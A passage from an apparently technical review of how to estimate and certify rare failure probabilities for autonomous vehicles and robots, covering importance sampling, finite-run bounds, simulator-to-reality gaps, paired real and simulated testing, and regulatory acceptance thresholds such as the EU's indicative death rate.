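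The number of runs that neural bridge sampling needs grows with the square of the logarithm of the failure probability. If the failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, plain sampling needs 1,000 times as many runs, but neural bridge sampling needs only about four times as many. However, the proof applies in the limit of many runs and very long sequences of small changes. For a finite study, it gives an approximate error, not a bound that a certifier can rely on.

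### A runway detector for a cargo aircraft

When each simulation takes a lot of computation and there are few variables, an analyst can instead learn a map of the conditions that cause failure and use it to calculate the probability of failure. Moss and colleagues did this in 2023 for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during a landing. They described each approach with two variables, the angle of descent and the distance to the runway. A flight simulator generated an image for each pair of values, and a failure was an image in which the network did not detect the runway.

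Bayesian safety validation fits a Gaussian process to the results so far and uses it to predict where the detector fails. It chooses new tests to explore uncertain regions, locate the boundary between success and failure, and sample the most likely failures. After 999 tests, 571 of which were failures, it estimated the failure probability at 0.58%. Plain sampling would have found about six failures in 999 tests and would have needed about 17,000 tests to reach a relative error of 10%.

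The researchers ran the search with each purpose alone on a problem with two failure regions and a known answer. With 90 tests, only locating boundaries gave an error of 94%, because the search could concentrate on one region and neglect the other. Using all three purposes reduced the error to 3.6%. Exploration is therefore necessary, even though most exploratory tests find no failure.

The 0.58% has no confidence bound that accounts for errors in the map. The researchers calculated it by applying the map to a grid of 250,000 points rather than running the detector at each one, and they don't know the true value. A grid also becomes impractical with more variables, since 500 values for each of six variables would give more than 10^16 points. The 0.58% applies to single images, not whole landings.

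Even so, Moss and colleagues report that the method was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying the learned components of an autonomous cargo aircraft, alongside the standard procedures for aviation software.

More recent methods still search for failures first and estimate their probability afterwards. For example, the diffusion-based search of Khandait and colleagues (2026) can serve as the first stage by finding dangerous runs. Better searches are less likely to miss a region of failures, but a certifier can't use them to determine the probability that one was missed.

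### The number of runs a guarantee requires

There is a limit to what any importance sampler can guarantee without knowing something about the failure set. Divide all possible circumstances into 10,000 groups that each make up 1/10,000 of actual use. Whatever sampling distribution the analyst chooses, at least one group receives no more than 1/10,000 of the draws. If the failures fill exactly that group, N independent runs all miss them with a probability of at least

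(1 − 1/10,000)^N.

Reducing this to 5% takes about 30,000 runs, the same number the zero-failure bound requires in real-world testing. A 460-run study can therefore give an accurate estimate but can't guarantee one. To guarantee a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 with fewer than 30,000 runs, the analyst has to assume something about where failures can lie.

Arief and colleagues assume that failures are monotone: if a circumstance causes a failure, every more extreme one does too. Under this assumption, one safe run at 7.0 m/s² in the braking example without glare shows that the car is safe at all gentler rates. Counting everything above 7.0 m/s² as a failure gives an upper limit on the failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000, compared with the true 2.5.

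The full method works in two stages. In the first, a neural network learns to separate safe circumstances from failures, using runs that any search can supply. The analyst then enlarges the predicted failure set until it includes every circumstance that the safe runs don't rule out. In the second stage, importance sampling estimates the probability of this enlarged set. The sampler has a component for the most likely point in each part of the set, so it doesn't miss any part. This stage doesn't need the simulator, because the network determines which points belong to the set.

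This approach works well for glare if the analyst includes it as a variable and assumes that more glare is never safer. Safe runs without glare then can't rule out failures with glare, so the method counts every event with glare as a failure. This gives an upper limit of about 13 in 100,000, just above the true 12.5. The limit is wrong only if the analyst leaves out glare or the assumption is false, as it would be for a detector that fails at only one angle of the sun.

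The researchers also tested the method on a simulated car that follows another for 60 seconds. Fifteen random numbers determined how the leader accelerated, and each study used 10,000 runs. The follower was a standard rule-based driver model, not a learned controller. Plain sampling found no crashes. The new method gave consistent upper and lower limits. Estimates from splitting and from the single-normal version of the cross-entropy method appeared too low.

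Arief and colleagues describe this car as only close to monotone, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover their own driving test. Their efficiency result shows that the number of runs needed rises slowly as failures become rarer, but it doesn't give the number needed for a particular system at, say, 95% confidence.

### A bound for a finite number of runs

*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, April 2026) gives a PAC bound that holds for a stated number of runs and doesn't assume monotone failures. The bound is like those for real-world testing, but adapted to weighted runs.

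The method first searches for a region where failures are likely and builds a sampler s for it. It then draws a share α of the runs from s and the rest from the operational distribution p:

q(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x).

This is called a defensive mixture. Since q(x) is never less than (1 − α)p(x), no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). If half of the runs come from p, for example, the largest possible weight is 2. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

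P̂ + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)),

where P̂ is the importance-sampling estimate and V is the sample variance of the weighted results. A good sampler makes V small. The last term depends only on the confidence level, the largest weight and the number of runs, and it protects against failures that the sample doesn't contain.

In the glare example, suppose the analyst draws half of the runs from a sampler that targets only hard braking. At 95% confidence, the last term is about 17/N. After 460 runs the bound is valid but still above 3.7%, which is too high to be useful. It can't fall to 2 in 10,000 until about 86,000 runs, which will include about nine glare crashes on average. The bound avoids the mistake of the 460-run study because it stays high until there are enough runs to reveal the failures the sampler missed.

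This protection requires many runs when failures are very rare. Even if no weight could exceed 1, the last term would be about 8.6/N at 95% confidence, so a bound of 1 in a million would take at least 8.6 million runs. Plain sampling reaches the same bound with 3 million runs if none of them fails.

The new bound is more useful when failures are common enough to appear in the sample and the certifier wants a bound close to the true value. If half of its runs use an ideal sampler, the new bound takes about 1.6 times fewer runs than plain sampling to come within 10% of a small failure probability, and about 16 times fewer to come within 1%.

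The published tests are of this kind, with failure probabilities near 1%. In one test, a car had to brake behind another. The researchers calculated which starting conditions were safe for braking at 8 m/s², then simulated a car that braked at only 3 m/s². It failed in 0.845% of those starting conditions, and the new bound approached this figure faster than the bound from plain sampling.

The other test involved a small four-rotor drone that had to stay within a range of heights for five seconds. Its starting state had twelve variables. With a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, the new method gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure probability, compared with 1.43% from plain sampling and a true value of about 1.37%. The researchers drew only 15% of the runs from the sampler because it modeled the failures imperfectly. Neither test used a learned controller.

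The certification company DNV, which took part in the research, explains the method for a wider audience in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. DNV says the result depends on three assumptions: that the simulator is realistic enough, that the operational distribution is suitable, and that the statistical conditions behind the bound hold. If the simulator can't produce glare, for example, the sample won't include it, however many runs the analyst makes.

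The simulator's speed may matter to certifiers as much as the choice of sampler. Guaranteeing at most 1 failure in a billion events, without assumptions about the failure set, takes about 3 billion runs without a failure. If each event lasts ten seconds and the simulator runs at 30 times real time, a thousand processors can finish the runs in about 12 days. If each run takes a minute, they need almost six years, and it becomes much more attractive to make an assumption, such as that failures are monotone.

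## Carrying a simulated estimate over to the real world

Running more simulations makes an estimate more precise but doesn't correct the simulator's errors. Suppose the simulated version of the 15 m follower can brake at 6.1 m/s², while the real car can brake at only 6 m/s². The simulated car then collides when the leader brakes harder than 7.20 m/s², and the real car collides when the leader brakes harder than 7.06 m/s². If leaders brake as in the importance-sampling example, the simulated car fails in 1.3 out of 100,000 events and the real one in 2.5. A billion simulated runs would give a very tight bound just above 1.3 in 100,000, which is about half the real car's failure rate.

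*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) gives basic bounds on failure probability that work for any robot, however complex. These bounds explicitly assume that the simulator exactly reproduces the random behaviour the robot will meet in use.

### The OpenPilot test of 2019

A simulated failure rate can be hard to interpret, as an early test of a commercial driving system shows. In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) tested OpenPilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for highways. They describe the test as the first independent evaluation of a complete commercial system.

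One study connected OpenPilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and ran it on about a kilometre of highway with five other vehicles. The weather and the other drivers' behaviour varied between runs, which lasted up to ten seconds. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds, so failures included near misses. The study used multilevel splitting to estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000 runs. At 20 m/s, a car covers 200 m in a ten-second run, so this is about one failure per 1,250 miles.

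Most real cars with OpenPilot also had radar, which CARLA couldn't simulate, so those cars might have avoided some of these crashes. The simulation also left out the system that monitors the driver's attention. But the real rate could be higher, because the simulation contained only the dangers someone had built into it.

OpenPilot had driven more than 10 million miles by then. One failure per 1,250 miles would mean 8,000 failures over 10 million miles, but human drivers were supervising and nobody had published rigorous safety statistics. The only real-world figures available for comparison were the rates at which safety drivers took over from various systems, and each company defined those rates differently.

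The individual failures were more informative than the rate. In one crash, direct sunlight blinded the camera, and the perception software correctly assigned a large uncertainty to the position of the car ahead. The planner handled this uncertainty badly and accelerated into the car. Neither part failed catastrophically, so testing them separately would not have revealed the problem.

### The total variation bound

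A general inequality connects the two failure probabilities. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that any one event has in reality and in simulation. Failure is one such event, so

P_real(failure) ≤ P_sim(failure) + TV.

The total variation (TV) distance covers every kind of mismatch between simulation and reality, including errors in the operational distribution. *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation* (2024) relates it to how well an ideal observer can tell real runs from simulated ones. Given a single run that is equally likely to be either, the observer guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½TV.

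This makes the inequality very demanding. If the follower always brakes as hard as it can, the observer can recognise the simulated car every time by its deceleration of 6.1 m/s². The distance is then 1, and the inequality permits any failure probability, even though the two cars' failure probabilities differ by only about 1 in 100,000. Simulated camera images cause the same problem if an ideal observer can tell that a computer generated them.

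Small errors also accumulate during a run. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) shows that if the distance is at most δ at each step, the real and simulated distributions of the machine's state overlap by at least (1 − δ)^T after T steps. With δ = 0.1%, the distance can reach 9.5% after 100 steps. Keeping it below 1 in 10 million over the same 100 steps would require a δ of about 1 in a billion.

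To certify a failure probability of at most 1 in 10 million, a certifier must show that the distance between the simulator and the real world is smaller than that. Real roads might contain a fatal circumstance that occurs once in 10 million runs and is missing from the simulator. Ruling this out with 95% confidence takes about 30 million real runs. If none of those runs fails, they show with the same confidence that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10 million, even without the simulator.

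Methods that measure the mismatch directly need just as much data. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) compares the model with the real system on N random samples and records the largest discrepancy. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, the probability that a new sample exceeds this discrepancy is at most ε. For an ε of 1 in 10 million and 95% confidence, N is again about 30 million.

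Vincent and colleagues also offer a version of their bound for imperfect simulators. Engineers assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by at most α, and add α to the bound. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the bound held with the stated confidence as long as the actual gap was no larger than α. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge that choosing α may be difficult. If engineers can't justify an α smaller than 1 in 1,000, the bound stays above 1 in 1,000 however many simulations they run.

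### Running the same scenarios twice

Testers can measure the simulator's average error instead of assuming a limit on it. Suppose a robot succeeds in 80 of 100 real trials. The simulator predicts 90 successes for the same 100 starting layouts, and an 87% success rate over 10,000 other layouts. It overestimates the success rate on the 100 layouts by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 87 − 10 = 77%. This is lower than the 80% from the real trials alone because the simulations suggest that the 100 layouts were slightly easier than usual.

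The benefit depends on the correlation r between real and simulated results for the same scenario. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, calculate the variance of the estimate from n paired runs and k additional simulations, with the best possible weight on the simulator:

(1/n) × (1 − r² × k/(k + n)) × (variance of a single real result).

With many simulated runs, pairing reduces the number of real runs needed by a factor of up to 1/(1 − r²), which is 1.3 for r = 0.5, about 2 for r = 0.7 and 5.3 for r = 0.9.

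In one test, Luo and colleagues combined 138 real driving episodes at intersections, which a simulator had reconstructed from the car's recordings, with 781 additional simulations. They measured the closest distance to another vehicle, and the correlation r between real and simulated values was 0.995. The combined estimate was as precise as one from 807 real episodes. The method helped much less with a four-legged robot's speed errors, where r was only 0.07. With 200 pairs of real and simulated runs and 400 additional simulations, the variance fell by less than 1%.

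Real and simulated runs usually correlate less closely in their pass/fail results than in a continuous measure such as distance. In the braking example, the smallest gaps of the real and simulated cars are almost perfectly correlated. But the simulated car avoids crashing in 45% of the runs where the real car crashes, so the correlation between their pass/fail results is only 0.74. At that correlation, pairing reduces the number of real runs needed by a factor of at most 2.2.

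If failures are rare and equally common in simulation and reality, r is roughly the share of real failures that also occur in simulation. An r of 0.9 therefore requires the simulator to predict nine out of ten individual failures. Existing simulators may fall far short of this. Luo and colleagues ran the same intersection scenarios in two kinds of simulation and recorded whether the time to collision fell below one second. Even between the two simulations, the correlation was only 0.43.

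Testers also need failures to measure the correlation. If a car fails once in 10 million runs, a thousand pairs of simulated and real runs will almost certainly contain no real failure, so testers can't use them to measure how well the simulator predicts one.

### Savings in robot trials

Paired testing is better suited to robot arms that learn manual tasks, because the arms fail often and each real trial takes a person's time. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced SureSim in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. It uses prediction-powered inference, a technique for combining a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. The resulting confidence intervals are valid even for small samples.

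They tested two learned controllers on picking up and placing objects, using 60 paired evaluations and up to 700 or 2,100 additional simulations. One had learned to handle only a tomato. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects.

| Controller | Test conditions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato controller | many objects | 0.72 | over 25% |
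| π0 | many objects, four starting positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0 | many objects, three easier starting positions | −0.05 | none |

In the third test, the real robot did well with most objects, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The researchers explain that simulation helps only if the differences between paired simulated and real results vary less than the real results do.

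At r = 0.72, the formula would allow savings of about half. SureSim saves less, partly because its intervals have to be valid for small samples. The method of Luo and colleagues doesn't guarantee this, and when Badithela and colleagues tested a method of that type, they found signs that its intervals became less reliable as they added simulations. SureSim can also do worse than using real trials alone. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026), it was less accurate than the average of 30 real trials, though the researchers gave it only 20 additional simulations and did little tuning.

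*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) avoids pairing. Like the sequential tests used to compare robot policies, its method keeps a running score for each possible success rate. It rules out a rate when the score reaches 20, and the remaining rates form the interval. Before each real trial, the method uses a collection of simulators to set how much to bet on the result. Poor simulators lead to poor bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid because only real results change the scores. On average, the intervals were 52% narrower than those from other methods, and 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer.

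Another approach uses the simulator only for training. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) test a new controller using real recordings of the older, known-safe controller it will replace. They weight the recordings by how much more or less often the new controller would have chosen the same actions. A bad simulator may produce a bad controller, but it can't invalidate the safety test. The test does require that the old controller sometimes take the actions the new one prefers, and that the weights stay below a known limit. If that limit is 10, the test needs at least ten times as many failure-free runs as the zero-failure bound requires.

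A simulator can rank controllers correctly and still overstate how well they work. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested five robot controllers on 45 matching real and simulated layouts. The two rankings were identical, but every controller had a higher success rate in simulation. An engineer could have used the simulated results to choose between controllers, but a certifier who used them to check a minimum success rate could have approved a controller that fell below it in the real world.

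### Learned world models

Building a conventional simulator takes a lot of work. For SureSim, the researchers had to obtain 3D models of about 120 objects, align the simulated cameras with the real ones and adjust the lighting. A learned world model is a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. It can create a new scene from a text description or a picture.

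Badithela and colleagues consider these models promising but warn that they can invent things and still struggle to reproduce real physics. They leave it to future work to measure how well the results correlate with real trials. *AnyRank* (2026) treats estimates from both simulators and world models as imperfect prior information, to be combined with real trials. Ordinary recordings contain few serious failures, so a world model trained on them is probably least reliable for the events that matter most to a certifier.

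### Checking the simulator part by part

A driving simulator contains models of the sensors, the vehicle and the surrounding traffic. Engineers can compare each model with real data, such as camera images, stopping distances on a test track and recorded lane changes. These comparisons need far less data than comparing crash rates, because even an uneventful drive provides evidence about each model.

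For the vehicle model, *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) bounds the simulator's error as a function of the system's state and control input, with a stated confidence. Engineers can use such a bound in a proof, as they do with bounds on perception errors. For traffic, Norden and colleagues used a driver model that earlier studies had checked against recordings of highway traffic.

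A small error in one part can still have a large effect on the result. The simulated follower's brakes are less than 2% too strong, which would look excellent in a validation report but nearly halves the estimated failure probability. Engineers therefore need to know how strongly the failure probability depends on each part before deciding how accurate its model must be.

Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that failures on ships can arise from interactions between subsystems that each work correctly. Engineers must also choose the right quantity to compare between simulation and reality. According to *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a robot may place objects as accurately in reality as in simulation while exceeding its force limits.

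The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems accepts simulation results only if the manufacturer shows that its simulation tools are credible, based on their capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with physical tests and describe the remaining uncertainty. This gives an authority grounds for trusting a simulator in the kinds of situation that the physical tests covered, but it does not quantify the error in the estimated probability of a rare failure.

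### Common and rare failures

The table shows how many real runs it takes to estimate a failure probability to within 10%, assuming unlimited simulations.

| Failure probability | Real runs alone | Paired, r = 0.5 | Paired, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 400 | 300 | 76 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 75,000 | 19,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 billion | 750 million | 190 million |

Pairing real trials with simulated ones can cut testing from weeks to days for a robot arm that drops every fifth object. But a car that fails once in 10 million runs still needs an impractical number of real runs, even with an excellent simulator.

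Better betting can't remove the need for many real runs when failures are rare. If no real run fails, the score that Chen and Weng use for a failure probability μ grows by a factor of at most 1/(1 − μ) per run, however good the simulators are. For a μ of 1 in 10 million, the score needs at least about 30 million runs to reach 20, which is as many runs as the zero-failure bound requires.

Simulation can still reduce real testing for rare failures by showing which conditions to test. Norden and colleagues found that direct sunlight and heavy rain caused many of OpenPilot's simulated failures, and engineers can recreate such conditions on a test track. Suppose low sun shines into a car's camera in 1 out of 10,000 braking events. If the car completes 3,000 track runs in low sun without a failure, it fails in at most 1 in 1,000 such events, with 95% confidence. Glare then causes a failure in at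 most 1 in 10 million braking events. This figure covers only glare, and it holds only if the estimate of how often glare occurs is accurate and the track runs resemble real encounters.

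## How low a failure probability must be

Suppose a certifier trusts an estimate that a driverless car causes one death in 10 million hours of driving. To decide whether to approve the car, the certifier still needs an acceptance threshold, the highest rate of harm it will tolerate. People have derived such thresholds from past accident rates, comparisons with human drivers, the natural risk of dying and the cost of further safety measures. These methods can produce thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

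### One in a billion flight hours

For large aircraft, regulators require that any catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable", which their guidance interprets as about 10^-9 per flight hour. The guidance also explains the origin of the figure. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about one in ten of these came from faults in the aircraft's systems. New designs were to do no worse, which left 10^-7 per hour for all system faults together. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

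10^-6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^-9 per hour.

The figure therefore limits each kind of catastrophic failure separately. Applying it to all of a car's fatal crashes together would require a total 100 times lower than aviation allows for system faults.

Aviation regulators don't apply the figure to software errors. Their software standard, DO-178C, instead requires stricter development and review for software whose failure would be more severe, because its drafters did not trust any method of calculating a failure probability for software. Kaindl and Kramer point out that ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in a car's electronics, likewise relies on rigorous development to make software risk acceptable, without explicitly estimating its probability. A certifier who wants a failure probability for a learned controller is therefore demanding more than certifiers normally require of conventional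 software, whose instructions reviewers can check against its requirements.

### A death rate for automated cars

In a footnote to its 2022 regulation on automated driving, the European Union suggests 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing automated vehicles to market. Manufacturers set their own criterion and may use another measure if they can show that it leaves no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

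The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) explains in its guidance that the figure comes from total road deaths in the EU. The figure does not account for how much better a careful driver does than the average one, although under the regulation manufacturers are to consider this difference where data exist. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time, and notes that people tolerate crashes by automated vehicles less readily than crashes by ordinary vehicles.

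Comparing the European figure with American death rates requires a speed, because

deaths per hour = deaths per mile × miles per hour.

Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for American drivers. At an average of 30 mph, that is about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours, more than three times the European figure. The ratio depends on the assumed speed.

| Average speed | EU figure, in deaths per 100 million miles | American rate, in deaths per 10 million hours |
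|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 30 mph | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 60 mph | 0.17 | 6.5 |

A shuttle that averages 10 mph can therefore meet the European figure while killing almost as many people per mile as American drivers do. In its comments on the draft regulation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) asked for criteria based on recent accidents in the same area and type of service. It gave automated valet parking as an example of a service for which decades-old national totals would be a poor guide. The French transport ministry's report, DGITM (2022), gives more specific reference rates and, for example, lists buses and coaches in urban public transport separately.

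Road testing alone can't easily show that a car meets the European figure. Showing this with 95% confidence takes 30 million hours of driving without a death. At 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, more than three times what Waymo's driverless fleet had covered by June 2026.

### Four ways to justify a threshold

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is broken, for example if its camera can't detect a pedestrian against low sun. Under ISO 21448, the standard for such hazards, developers must set an acceptance criterion and justify it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists four principles developers can use.

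- Globally at least as good (known by its French initials, GAMAB): the new system carries no more total risk than the one it replaces.
- Positive risk balance: the harm that the system prevents outweighs any new harm that it causes.
- Minimum endogenous mortality: the system adds only a small fraction to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.
- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the developer keeps reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

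The failure threshold depends on which human drivers the certifier compares the vehicle with. If careful drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the average driver (an illustrative figure), comparing the vehicle with them halves the threshold. The number of death-free miles needed to test whether the vehicle meets it then rises from 275 million to 550 million. Careful drivers' actual death rate is unknown because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

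The mortality principle, developed by European railway engineers, sets a limit without comparison to human drivers. The engineers take the lowest natural death rate, that of older children and young teenagers, to be 2 in 10,000 a year. They allow a new technology to add up to a twentieth of this, or 1 in 100,000 a year. For someone who spends 300 hours a year in a car, the limit is about 3.3 × 10^-8 per hour, a third of the European figure. The two are not quite comparable, because the European figure includes deaths outside the car.

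ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") sets no fixed failure rate. Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars already meets its threshold, and an extra sensor that costs £100 per car per year would prevent one death every two years. If society values preventing a death at about the £2 million this would cost, the cost is not out of proportion, and the operator has to fit the sensor.

### A careful driver written as an equation

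Regulators can avoid the missing statistics on careful drivers by specifying what a good driver would manage in a particular situation. The European Union does this for a vehicle that cuts in ahead of an automated car. Provided the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in exceeds

v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2.

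Here v is the closing speed, β the car's braking rate (6 m/s² if everyone on board is seated and belted), ρ the 0.1 s it takes to start braking, and τ the 0.3 s it takes to reach full braking. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.64 s, or a gap of about 27 m. If the other vehicle cuts in closer than that, the car may hit it but should reduce the impact.

In some respects this is a stricter standard than a careful human could meet. The same regulation's rules for junctions assume that other drivers need 1.5 s to react.

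The regulation also requires the car to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, unless another vehicle has cut in. If the leader can brake at 9 m/s², the follower with the 15 m gap in the braking example would fail this requirement because it would need 21.1 m, while the follower with the 30 m gap would pass. The certifier can reject the first car without knowing its failure probability. But the rule's writers had to decide that full braking is common enough for every car to have to handle it, and that closer cut-ins are not common enough to require this.

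According to the JRC, a manufacturer must meet these specific requirements, including passing the listed scenarios, and also show that the remaining risk in unusual situations is acceptable.

### From an acceptance criterion to a test target

Even a well-justified death rate is of little direct use to a test engineer, because deaths are too rare to count in a test programme. ISO 21448 gets around this by working backwards from harm to the behaviour that causes it. An annex illustrates the method with an emergency braking system that brakes for no reason. In simplified form,

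A = R × P₁ × P₂ × P₃,

where A is the acceptable rate of harm and R the rate of unwanted braking. P₁ is the probability that another vehicle is close behind, P₂ the probability that its driver then can't avoid a collision, and P₃ the probability that the collision injures someone seriously.

Suppose the developer accepts one serious injury from unwanted braking in 100 million hours, and the three probabilities are 10%, 10% and 1% (illustrative numbers). Then

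R = 10^-8 / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) = 10^-4 per hour,

or one unwanted braking in 10,000 hours. The engineers can show this with 95% confidence by driving 30,000 hours without one. To test the injury rate directly, they would need 300 million hours without an injury.

The saving depends entirely on the three probabilities. If each is twice as high as assumed, a system that only just meets its target will cause eight times the acceptable number of injuries. The method also only covers hazards that someone has thought of.

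Abbaspour and colleagues explain that developers divide the overall criterion among classes of scenario and set a measurable target for each, to be tested in simulation, on a track or on the road. They also warn against leaving components out because an older standard, ISO 26262, treats them as harmless. Under that standard, even a life-threatening malfunction needs no special safety measures if the situation is very rare and drivers can normally control it. In their example, the perception software of a hands-free driving feature wrongly judges a road to be suitable. The malfunction analysis put the feature in the lowest category, but the analysis under ISO 21448 still found a hazard that required an acceptance criterion.

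The JRC describes three ways to show that a car meets its threshold. A manufacturer can simulate each scenario many times and weight the results by how often the scenario occurs. It can run the current software through complete recordings of earlier trips. Or it can set separate thresholds for smaller problems that would have to occur together to cause harm. For example, if a crash requires both the camera and the radar to miss a vehicle, and each does so independently in at most 1 encounter out of 1,000, both miss it in at most 1 out of a million. Testing each sensor takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, whereas testing the pair directly would take 3 million. Independence is hard to justify, however, because heavy spray, for instance, might affect both sensors.

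### Numbers and processes in the rules of 2026

The draft of the UN forum's June 2026 rules did not prescribe a single performance figure, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). One version of the rules is Global Technical Regulation No. 26, according to Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), and the parallel version is UN Regulation 185, according to an amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

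How much evidence a manufacturer's safety case needs is still partly undecided. A guide to interpreting the rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), was still a draft in the spring and was due to go to the responsible working party in September. It is meant partly to help authorities apply the rules in the same way, and until they do, two authorities could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same car.

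The EU combines an indicative death rate with scenario tests, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reporting from vehicles in use. It also allows manufacturers to register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year. This limit reduces the harm if the estimate behind a vehicle's approval was too optimistic, though it doesn't make the vehicle safer. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted the limit for automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly, and added test scenarios for it.

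Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads to be safer overall. The Act does not specify a failure rate. As of 2025, the government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States has no federal approval before sale. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) contrasts European type approval with the American system, in which manufacturers assess their own automated vehicles and publish voluntary safety reports. Federal regulators can still investigate crashes and demand recalls. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the American representative said her government intended to publish the global rules for public comment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). China's representative said at the same meeting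 that China's regulation would build on the UN draft and add more detailed provisions.

Standards for industrial robots set numerical requirements mainly for protective functions. For an emergency stop, for example, they commonly require less than one dangerous failure per million hours. They also limit the force with which a robot may touch different parts of the body. These requirements apply whether or not the robot's controller is learned, and they don't measure how often a learned controller makes a mistake. They may be enough for a robot arm whose speed and force have hard limits, but not for a robot that carries hot drinks, because a mistake made at low speed and force can still injure someone.

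### A third-party test with a crash rate

In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues, led from the University of Michigan, proposed that independent organisations test automated cars before large-scale use. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, they combine a pass/fail test of basic skills with an estimate of the crash rate.

The skills test resembles a driving test. For each skill, the researchers use recordings of human traffic to decide how demanding the test cases should be. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, they calculate how hard the car must brake and compare this with how hard people braked in similar situations. They leave out trivial cases and cases harder than any that people managed. The car attempts each remaining case three times, and a single collision fails it.

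The researchers estimate the crash rate by importance sampling in a simulated town where other drivers make mistakes about as often as real ones.

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried both tests on Autoware, an open-source driving system. It passed 6 of the 14 skills and failed 8. The table shows three of each.

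| Skill | Test cases | Runs with a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | pass |
| Follow another vehicle | 40 | 0% | pass |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crossing | 50 | 0% | pass |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 2.6% | fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% | fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crossing | 33 | 78.8% | fail |

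The verdicts on left turns and on pedestrians away from a crossing are the same, although the collision shares differ thirtyfold. Premise 2 describes this weakness of pass/fail tests, but here the collision shares do show the difference. These shares are not failure probabilities in traffic, because the researchers deliberately chose more of the difficult cases.

A pass is also weaker evidence than it may appear, because the researchers' claim of 95% confidence assumes that a car which passes one case will probably pass similar ones. Without this assumption, passing all 36 cases would rule out only failure probabilities above 8%, even if the cases had been drawn at random.

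In about 3,500 simulated laps, Autoware crashed at an estimated rate of once per 332 miles, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers in Michigan. The laps also exposed a fault that no one had written a test scenario to find. At a small roundabout, the car sometimes stopped and did not start again after another vehicle edged into its path. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

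The estimate leaves out perception errors, because the researchers gave Autoware the true positions of all surrounding objects. It includes crashes in which Autoware had the right of way but did not yield to an aggressive driver. Liu and colleagues compare the estimate with the rate for human drivers but don't propose a maximum crash rate, so a regulator that adopted their tests would still have to choose one.

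### A repeated fault behind a good average

According to premise 3, acceptable and unacceptable systems differ in how often they fail and how badly. Philip Koopman has long argued that a good average safety record is not enough, most recently with the law professor William Widen in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). One concern is that an automated fleet may shift risk onto other people. If human drivers cause ten deaths per billion miles, eight of people in vehicles and two of pedestrians, a fleet that causes two deaths in vehicles and four of pedestrians over the same distance would reduce total deaths by 40% but double pedestrian deaths.

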